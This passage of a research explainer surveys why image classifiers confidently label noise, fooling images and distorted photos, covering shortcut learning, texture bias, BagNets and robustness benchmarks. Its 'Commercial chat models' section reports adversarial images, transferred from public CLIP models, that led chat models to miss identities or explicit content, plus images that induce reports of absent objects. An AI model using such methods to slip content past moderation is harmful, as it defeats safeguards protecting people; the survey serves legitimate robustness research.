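The last test is hard because the researchers picked the alternative labels by eye to be tempting. An orange curve helped people narrow the options but wasn't enough to single out a volcano. The network chose from all 1,000 labels, including those alternatives, and still assigned more than 99 percent confidence to one.

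Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static by starting from random pixels and using gradients to change them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified the image with more than 99 percent confidence. Participants saw three of these images and chose the one that matched a category, with five real photos of that category as a guide. They did no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image. People had done better with evolved static, perhaps because many of those images contain a small shape near the centre, as Zhou and Firestone noticed.

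In a final experiment, the team searched 10,000 evolved images for ones to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and used 20 of them. When people chose among similar-looking alternatives, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. They should have agreed often if the images contained features that any good visual system would use.

Zhou and Firestone compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* one, and did not claim that people spontaneously see the objects. They noted that a classifier must choose a label, so it cannot express the difference between resembling a dog and being one. This is a fair defence of the label, but it doesn't explain the high confidence, because a network that must choose can still spread its probability over every class that fits.

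### Models trained on images and captions

CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It learned from pictures paired with captions. One part of it turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *g*(*x*), called an embedding, and another turns a caption *c* into a list *f*(*c*) of the same length. Their cosine similarity measures how well the two match:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

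The maximum similarity score is 1, but even a well-matched photo and caption usually reach only about 0.3. To classify an image, one compares it with captions such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the best match.

Users can write any caption for CLIP, so it can have a label for noise, which an ImageNet classifier lacks. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to compare a noise image with the titles of ten famous paintings and with the caption "random noise image". The image scored between 0.12 and 0.18 for the titles and 0.28 for the correct description.

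The extra caption did not help with optimized images. The team used gradients to create a single picture that matched all ten titles at once, always improving its worst match:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \min_{k}\, s(x, c_k)$$

The resulting image was meaningless to people but scored at least 0.54 for every title, while the paintings scored about 0.3 for their own titles. It scored only 0.24 for "random noise image". In a second test, one image optimized for 25 ImageNet classes matched their names better than 99.92 percent of the validation photos of those classes did. It also outscored most photos from the other 975 classes, probably because many of their names are related in meaning. Two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP, were vulnerable to a version of the attack that starts from an ordinary picture.

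Such an image could disrupt a search engine by becoming the top result for many unrelated requests. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports this effect in several image-text models, using an image optimized on only 100 text queries.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to a gap between CLIP's image embeddings and its caption embeddings. The two occupy separate areas, so no ordinary photo gets very close to its caption, and an unusual image may get closer. When they moved the two areas closer together, the picture that had outscored 99.92 percent of photos outscored only 3.2 percent. A new picture optimized against the altered model still outscored 63.2 percent. The gap seems to matter, but narrowing it doesn't stop an attacker who repeats the search.

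The gap can't be the whole explanation either, because models that never learned from captions have the same weakness. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-value-at-a-time search to a white image. They tested CLIP and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. For DINOv3, the target for each ImageNet class was the average embedding of 50 photos of that class. The search changed fewer than 1 percent of the colour values on average. The resulting images matched their intended class better than any of the other 999 classes in 94.1 percent of cases for CLIP and 85.8 percent for DINOv3.

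Images with the same number of randomly placed dots did hardly better than chance, so the effect comes from the optimization, not from the images being nearly blank. Blending an optimized image with a real photo of its class often lowered the similarity to the target before raising it again. The dots therefore produce a similar embedding from quite different pixels, rather than acting as a faint version of the photo. An image that works on one model generally doesn't work on another.

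The team also tested BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images. Pictures with no visible anatomy had an average similarity of 0.51 to radiology reports, compared with 0.41 for the X-rays the reports described.

### Photos changed until people cannot recognize them

A fooling image can also start as an ordinary photo. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took photos that a network labelled correctly and changed them as much as possible while keeping the label. If *x* is the photo, *y* its label and *f* the classifier, the new image *x′* must satisfy

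$$\lVert x' - x \rVert > \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

Ordinary adversarial examples stay close to the original photo but change the classifier's label. In Borji's procedure, by contrast, each step raises the probability of the original label, and the program pushes the image away whenever it gets too close to the photo.

For CIFAR-10's small photos, the largest distance was 16, an average change of about 0.29 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures then looked like coloured noise, but ResNet-18 kept every label with near 100 percent confidence. In a small trial, five people labelled 85 percent of the original photos correctly but only 8 percent of the most heavily changed ones, for which they usually answered "cannot tell". The 8 percent comes from only 12 judgements, and the same people's results were no different with ordinary random noise of equal strength.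 The trial therefore shows that the pictures became unrecognizable, but not that the optimized changes were harder for people than random noise.

Borji used other networks as a larger, though imperfect, substitute for human judges. VGG-11, another network trained on CIFAR-10, still labelled 48.5 percent of the most altered pictures correctly, compared with 14.5 percent after equally strong random noise, so some evidence of the object had survived, though people could not use it. On altered photos from ten ImageNet classes, however, ResNet-152 kept its labels, while CLIP recognized only 33 percent of the most altered photos, compared with 61 percent after equally strong noise. VGG-16 gave none of those most altered photos the same label as ResNet-152. For these larger photos, the evidence supporting the label was mostly specific to the network used in the search.

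Adversarial training, the standard defence against subtle attacks, trains a network on images that an attack has already altered. It did not help against Borji's procedure. Borji tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 45 percent of subtly attacked photos correctly, compared with none for the undefended network, and the procedure still succeeded on every photo. This makes sense, since adversarial training trains a network to keep its label when a photo changes slightly but does not train it to drop the label when the object disappears.

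### Commercial chat models

Searches have succeeded against every newer classifier and image encoder in these tests, including vision transformers and DINOv3. The evidence on commercial chat models that accept images is less direct. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to alter pictures subtly, then showed them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Across hundreds of attacks meant to disguise a person's identity or hide explicit content, the success rate ranged from 22 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the task. The attacks did not require access to the chat models' weights.

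*GHOST* (2025) used an image generator to make natural-looking pictures that led a chat model to report an object that was not there. Pictures optimized for one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, had the same effect on GPT-4o 66.5 percent of the time. Both papers used pictures that people can make sense of, so they show that chat models can misreport what an image contains, but not whether a search could find static that makes a chat model confidently name an object. That is especially uncertain because a chat model, unlike AlexNet, can answer that the picture shows only noise.

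## Why parts and textures can be enough for a confident answer

The evolved image that AlexNet labelled "baseball" showed little more than red stitching on white. If such stitching appears only on baseballs in the training photos, a network can reduce its loss by treating it as strong evidence for the class, whether or not a ball is present. Small parts and textures often separate ImageNet's classes well, which explains many confident answers to pictures that contain no object.

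### Training rewards any feature that separates the classes

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved this task by checking the shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller) or checking the position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance on test images where position no longer indicated the class. Test images from the same source as the training images could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the right answer on them.

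The cross-entropy loss also gives a network little reason to learn a second feature once the first one works. For a training photo with correct class *y*, the loss changes with that class's logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

The cross-entropy loss changes with the correct class's score at a rate of $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. At the start of training, $p_y$ is about 0.001, so the rate is about −0.999. If skin texture alone raises the probability of "Indian elephant" to 0.99, the rate is only −0.01. The photo then has about a hundredth of its original influence on the weights, so the network may never learn much about trunks and ears.

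A training photo that showed elephant skin on a sofa, labelled "sofa", would teach the network to lower its elephant logit when it detects that texture. But ImageNet has no photos of elephant skin labelled "no object", so training has not taught the network to do the same when a synthetic pattern contains the texture without the elephant.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that can use only small parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which many of the 3-by-3 filters are replaced with 1-by-1 filters, so that each feature vector in the last layer depends on a square of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over all *P* patches:

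$$z_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} z_k^{(i)}$$

A BagNet averages the class evidence from an image's patches, and softmax turns the averages into probabilities. The averages don't depend on where the patches are, so a BagNet cannot detect whether a wheel is attached to a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle.

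With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 percent of the image, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photos. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9 percent. The most informative patches were often ones a person would not choose. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

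To see how a texture can beat an object, suppose a BagNet divides each image into 100 patches. Every patch of elephant skin puts "Indian elephant" 25 points ahead of all the other classes, and every other patch favours no class. In a photo where the elephant fills 36 patches, about the share that an average ImageNet object fills, the average lead is 36 × 25 / 100 = 9 points. If the other 999 classes are tied, confidence is

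$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + 999} \approx 0.89$$

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Image | Patches with skin | Lead per patch | Average lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an elephant | 36 | 25 | 9 | 0.89 |
| The same patches in random order | 36 | 25 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Photo of a more distant elephant | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Elephant skin filling the frame | 100 | 25 | 25 | above 0.999999 |
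| Crude imitation of skin filling the frame | 100 | 9 | 9 | 0.89 |

The classifier is most confident about the image with no elephant because that image has no background to dilute the evidence, and the formula doesn't penalize a missing trunk. Even an imitation whose patches each provide about a third as much evidence as the real elephant's gets the same confidence as the real photo if it covers the whole image. Repeated motifs in evolved images can raise the classifier's confidence in the same way.

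In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a picture of nothing but elephant skin. It classified the picture as "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.814. The texture also gave some support to other classes, and most of the remaining probability went to the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan.

ResNet-50 averages its features over 49 positions before its final weighted sum, so each of its logits is also an average of local scores, plus a constant. Unlike a BagNet's scores, these can depend on a large part of the picture. Brendel and Bethge tested how much distant parts interact by masking several patches one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, the effects of masking each one nearly added up to the effect of masking them all, as they would in a BagNet.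 Deeper networks showed more interaction. They also scrambled photos with a program that keeps local texture but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, though people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize.

### Pitting shape against texture

These results show that local evidence can be enough, but a network might still rely on shape when both are available. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used a style-transfer program to make 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that four ImageNet networks had labelled correctly. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories, and the team mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to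 the same 16.

The usual score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9 percent of such answers. The figure was 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

The training photos seem to matter more than the network's design. Researchers repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0 percent on the original ImageNet but only 10.0 percent when trained and tested on the repainted version. ResNet-50 reached 79.0 percent on the repainted version, so it could use larger structures when texture didn't help. After training on the repainted photos,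 its shape bias was 81 percent.

### A tenth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a photo that keeps a classifier confident. Their program repeatedly replaces the least important pixels with the average colour, and looks for a small set *S* of original pixels that satisfies

$$p_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

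Here *c* is the label the network gave the whole photo, $x_S$ is the photo with everything outside *S* masked, and τ is a chosen confidence threshold. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, needed only 9.1 percent of the pixels on average to keep a confidence of at least 0.9. The pixels that were kept often looked meaningless and lay outside the object, such as along the plate and the table in a photo of a pizza, or in the sky in a photo of a traffic light.

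A network can find strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people, which Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation. On CIFAR-10's small photos, ordinary networks were about as accurate with 95 percent of the pixels masked as with the whole photo. Four people who tried 100 of the masked images were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the remaining 5 percent of pixels were chosen at random instead, the networks' accuracy fell to chance, so it mattered which pixels remained.

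This choice makes the masked photos a kind of fooling image, made by deleting pixels rather than generating them. Like many fooling images, they worked poorly on other networks. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8 percent of its own masked photos correctly, but another ResNet-18 with different starting weights classified only 25.8 percent of them correctly.

To test whether the pixels carry real information about the class, the team trained new networks on only the reduced images. An Inception-v3 trained on a tenth of each ImageNet photo was right on 71.4 percent of similarly reduced test photos, compared with about 77.5 percent for the original network on whole photos. But the original network had selected the pixels to support its own label, so their positions may reveal that label to the new network. For that reason, I would not take this result as proof that a tenth of an ordinary photo is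 enough.

Border pixels can be enough for a confident answer even though the network may not depend on them when the whole photo is available. In 1,000 ImageNet photos, the sufficient pixels clustered along the edges, which suggests that Inception-v3 makes heavy use of backgrounds. But a photo can have several sufficient sets of pixels, and on CIFAR-10 two search methods found them in different places. Carter and colleagues traced one network's cluster at the bottom edge to the way the search broke ties.

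### Texture or local shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that cue-conflict images exaggerate the role of texture. The "texture" in these images also includes colours and bits of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that averages over positions. The people in the original experiment chose their answers by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

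Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photos from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photos.

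| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. This result and the cue-conflict result can both be true of the same network, because the shuffling and smoothing test measures what a network needs to recognize a photo, while the cue-conflict test measures which cue determines its answer when two conflict.

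The filter left about half of the texture by the team's own measures, so the 80 percent figure does not measure accuracy without texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between tiles and damages the patches a BagNet would use. A 33-pixel square fits inside one tile at about 44 percent of its possible positions with the coarse grid, but at only about 2 percent with the fine grid. A network that used only small patches could therefore also do badly on the finer shuffle.

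Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original test. When ImageNet convolutional networks could answer with any of their classes, they named the shape in only 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent. A ratio of two such small numbers is a poor measure of how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has the same shape bias as one that names the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent.

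Their replacement uses separate images for the two cues, so it measures how well a network can use each one alone instead of making them compete. It has ten categories that people can recognize by shape and ten that they can recognize by texture, and the score depends on how high the network ranks the correct class. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, which is close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. On average, ImageNet convolutional networks labelled 46 percent of the shape images and 63 percent of the texture images correctly.

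The 63 percent figure supports the patch-based account, even though the same paper challenges the claim of a texture bias. These networks can use shape, but they can also identify a class from a repeating pattern, at least for classes with a distinctive one, such as strawberry and brain coral. The distinction between texture and local shape matters less for synthetic images. Elephant skin is a texture and the fingers in tench photos are a local shape, but both fit in a small patch and neither requires the rest of the object.

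### Larger models and web data

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed a test that models cannot pass using local evidence alone. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 tiles. One arrangement of the tiles might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, so guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed about 1 percent of the time.

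BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7 percent. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 23.6 percent, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from images and captions, scored 77.8 percent. Both transformers were about 75 percent accurate on ImageNet, so this gap doesn't show up on ordinary photos. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels or captions, scored 61.1 percent. Captions therefore aren't necessary for recognizing overall arrangement, though SigLIP's training differed in too many ways to show what caused its higher score.

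Recognizing whole shapes seems to require connections between distant patches of the image. When Doshi and colleagues limited each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to information from its nearest neighbours, the anagram score dropped sharply. Blocking only the nearest neighbours made little difference. Training on repainted photos greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score, so a network can get a higher shape bias by using texture less, without becoming better at recognizing whole shapes.

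On cue-conflict images, models trained on web data show a shape bias between those of ResNet-50 and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60 percent for a large CLIP model. Most chat models that could answer multiple-choice questions about the images scored between 53 and 74 percent. One of these models scored between 49 and 72 percent depending on whether it was asked to attend to texture or shape. On the newer test, all the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models that Kim and colleagues tried preferred shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift toward shape when language guides the training of an image classifier on a small version of ImageNet.

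Training can also increase a classifier's use of shape without more data. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became clear, imitating the development of human sight from birth to age 25. With 1.5 million training images, shape bias rose from 34 percent under ordinary training to as much as 90 percent. A milder version reached 70 percent and raised accuracy on ordinary photos from 63.0 to 65.0 percent.

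The strongest version also named 36.2 percent of the abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes, compared with 8.7 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15.2 percent for GPT-4o and 21.2 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so these figures don't show how well current chat models would do.

Using shape better doesn't necessarily protect a model from fooling images. CLIP and DINOv3 are the kinds of model that do well on shape tests, yet a search could still find images of a few coloured dots on a white background whose embeddings matched those of real objects.

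### Patterns, drawings and static

The patch-based account fits patterned synthetic images best, because they can contain a class's texture or parts without the object. It also helps explain why classifiers fail when an object's shape is present but its texture is missing. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found that ImageNet networks recognized black silhouettes much less accurately than people did, and line drawings even less accurately. Missing texture may not be the only cause, since a line drawing also differs from a photo in its large empty areas and sharp black lines. Noise and blur can also damage the texture in ordinary photos while leaving the outline visible.

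The labels that networks give to raw noise are harder to explain this way, because nobody has put a class's texture into it. A chance match with fine texture could explain labels such as "doormat", but not Inception-v4's "kite". It also doesn't predict whether the network's confidence will be high or low.

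## Photographs with noise and other distortions added

A distorted photo still has a correct label, so researchers can test people and networks on the same photos. In 2018, people did much better than ImageNet classifiers on most kinds of distortion. By 2025, the best vision models matched or beat the best human participants on a set of new distortions, although ResNet-50 still did far worse than the average person.

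### How noise passes through the filters

A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so adding noise *n* to a photo *x* adds the filter's response to the noise:

$$w \cdot (x + n) = w \cdot x + w \cdot n$$

The extra term is the filter's response to pure static, typically 6.5σ for the 7-by-7 edge filter in the earlier example and 1.4σ for the filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. On a clean edge with pixel values of σ on one side and −σ on the other, the first filter gives 42σ and the second gives 2σ. Noise therefore changes their outputs by about 15 and 71 percent, respectively, with the larger effect on filters for fine detail.

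On a blank wall, both filters should output zero. Noise makes their outputs positive in some places and negative in others, and these errors would cancel if a later layer averaged them. But the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only positive errors remain. ResNet-50 then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. For the fine-detail filter, the largest of nine independent errors averages about 2.1σ, slightly more than the filter's response to the real edge in the clean photo. Later filters, which detect combinations of edges such as a rim or a handle, then receive false edge signals from all over the wall.

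Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015), in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, examined which spatial frequencies a network's filters let through. The GoogLeNet filters they plotted passed high frequencies as well as low ones, so the first layer turned a noisy photo into a set of noisy feature maps. They found the same tendency in several networks and concluded that noise reaches the last convolutional layer.

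Blurring a photo first removes some of the noise, but it also removes detail that the network uses. Heravi and colleagues tested this on images that each network had originally classified correctly. For a CIFAR-10 network, noise with a standard deviation of 40 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale cut accuracy to 42.4 percent, and slight blurring raised it to 65.3 percent. When the noise had a standard deviation of only 1, the same blurring lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 90.7 percent. AlexNet, which works on larger images, lost less from the blurring. No fixed filter can remove all the noise, because white noise also contains the low frequencies that carry an object's broad shape.

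Distorting a photo harms some of a network's filters more than others. Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, ran distorted photos through AlexNet and replaced one filter's output at a time with that filter's output for the clean photo. They ranked the filters by how much each replacement raised accuracy. Correcting the top half of the filters in any single layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the first layer, blur mainly harmed filters that detect edges, while noise harmed these filters and those that respond to patches of colour.

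This procedure needs the clean photo, which a deployed system doesn't have, so Borkar and Karam trained small extra layers to estimate the corrections. They also noticed that when AlexNet still labelled a distorted photo correctly, its confidence dropped as the distortion got stronger. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs tend to drift towards the optimal constant solution.

### People and networks on the same distorted photos

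Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Each person saw a photo for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. For the networks, the team added up the softmax probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total. The 12 experiments had three to six participants each and produced 82,880 human answers.

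People and networks did about equally well when the team removed a photo's colours or swapped them for their opposites. People did slightly better when the team lowered the contrast, randomly shifted the wave patterns that make up a photo, or gave every photo the same mix of wave frequencies. People did much better with uniform noise, blur, rotation, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles a photo's local or overall structure.

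The 2017 version of the study by Geirhos and colleagues gives exact figures for uniform noise, using an older set of networks. The team converted each photo to greyscale, cut its contrast to 30 percent, and then shifted each pixel's brightness by a random amount, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The maximum shift is called the noise width.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 | Noise width that lowers accuracy to about 46% |
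|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were more accurate than people on photographs without noise, but people tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise before their accuracy fell to the same level. The eidolon distortion produced a similar gap. At one intermediate strength, people averaged 75.3 percent accuracy and the three networks averaged 38.3 percent.

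Geirhos and colleagues suggested that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, whereas a network may treat it as part of the object's surface. They didn't test this, but a 2018 result supports the idea that noise does more than hide the object. With heavy noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every photo "bottle", as AlexNet and GoogLeNet had in 2017. If its probabilities had evened out over the 1,000 classes, "dog" would have had the highest total, because it covers over a hundred of them. The noise must therefore have counted as evidence for "bottle".

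Later networks narrowed some of these gaps, but blur remained difficult. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review of such comparisons, reports that no network it covered came close to matching people on blurred photos.

### Training on one kind of noise

One remedy is to train on distorted photos. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for each of several distortions, using the same 16 categories. Each network classified photos with the distortion it had trained on more accurately than people did, so neither the design nor the training method prevents a network from classifying noisy photos.

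Training a network on one distortion usually didn't help it recognize images with another. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some.

Training on more kinds of images didn't solve the problem either. The team trained one network on every kind of image in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all eight kinds they had trained on. On the noise left out of their training, their accuracy was between 11 and 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent for guessing and over 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

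A plausible reason is that different kinds of noise are best removed in different ways. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a limited amount, so averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. Salt-and-pepper noise makes some pixels extreme and leaves the rest unchanged, so ignoring the extreme values works better than averaging them in. Learning to handle one kind of noise therefore wouldn't necessarily teach a network to handle the other.

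### ImageNet-C

To make results from different laboratories comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, released ImageNet-C. Its 15 distortions, each at five levels of severity, fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
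- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these distortions, because the test was meant to measure how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

Some distortions are harder than others, so the main score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for distortion *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

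$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean over all 15 distortions is 100 percent for AlexNet by definition and 76.7 percent for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean photos, so a second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing. ResNet-50 got 105.0 percent on this score, slightly worse than AlexNet.

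*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports average accuracies that show how both scores can be right. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 percent on clean photos to 39.2 percent on ImageNet-C, a loss of 36.9 points. AlexNet got only 21.1 percent on ImageNet-C, but it started at about 56.5 percent, so it lost slightly less, 35.4 points.

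Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet once they accounted for accuracy. That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost on corrupted images. ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet by the share of clean accuracy kept, 52 percent to 37 percent. Some larger networks of the time improved on both of the benchmark's scores. ResNeXt-101, a wider relative of ResNet, had a mean corruption error of 62.2 percent and a relative mean corruption error of 80.1 percent.

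The paper calls these classifiers "decidedly subhuman", but it didn't test people on ImageNet-C. The evidence for that comparison came from other experiments, including the 2017 one with uniform noise.

### What training with noisy photos achieved

Rusak and colleagues showed that training with noise could help with other distortions after all. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the photos in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and the best standard deviation was about 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. They also tried a harder version in which a second, small network learns to produce the pixel noise that causes the most errors, while the classifier learns to label the noisy photos correctly.

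| ResNet-50 after | Clean photos | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Training with repainted photos | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus repainted photos | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's own distortions, so the last column, which excludes noise, is the fairer test of transfer. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy there by 4.8 points. On the three noise distortions, accuracy rose from about 27 to 59 percent, calculated from the averages. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from distortions like the one used in training, but accuracy also rose somewhat on blur, weather and digital effects, with almost no loss on clean photos.

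This doesn't contradict the 2018 failure. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far more severe noise. That study had also cut the photos' contrast to 30 percent, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. Training on moderate noise may teach a network to rely less on fine detail, which would also help with blur and compression. Severe noise may require a solution specific to that noise.

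Training on learned noise made the classifier much more robust to other pixel noise. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median amount of Gaussian noise needed to produce a wrong label typically changed each colour value by about 0.10, again on a scale from 0 to 1. This rose to 0.19 after training with Gaussian noise and 0.35 after training with learned noise. When the learned noise could include small patterns spanning neighbouring pixels, accuracy on simulated snow also improved, perhaps because those patterns resemble snowflakes.

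Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10 points, to 29.1 percent. Adversarially trained networks did especially badly on foggy and low-contrast images.

### Why the old distortions are no longer new

ImageNet-C measures how a network handles unfamiliar distortions only if the network's training photos don't contain them. That was a reasonable assumption for ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photos. But many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include blurry snapshots, snowstorms and heavily compressed files.

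In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related words. They easily found similar images for all four groups of distortions. High accuracy on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on such images.

They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

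| Distortion | What happens to the photo |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photos with a similar average colour replace small tiles of the picture |
| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways, and the colour channels shift apart |
| Vertical Lines | Short, slightly bent strokes replace the picture, each in the average colour of its area |
| Geometric Shapes | Between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures cover it |
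| Stickers | Between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photos cover it |
| Luminance Checkerboard | The squares of a 14-by-14 grid become alternately lighter and darker |

Each distortion again has five levels. At the strongest level, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90 percent of the object. The team applied every distortion to 273 photos in each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and tool, to make 131,040 test images. They removed photos that could belong to more than one category.

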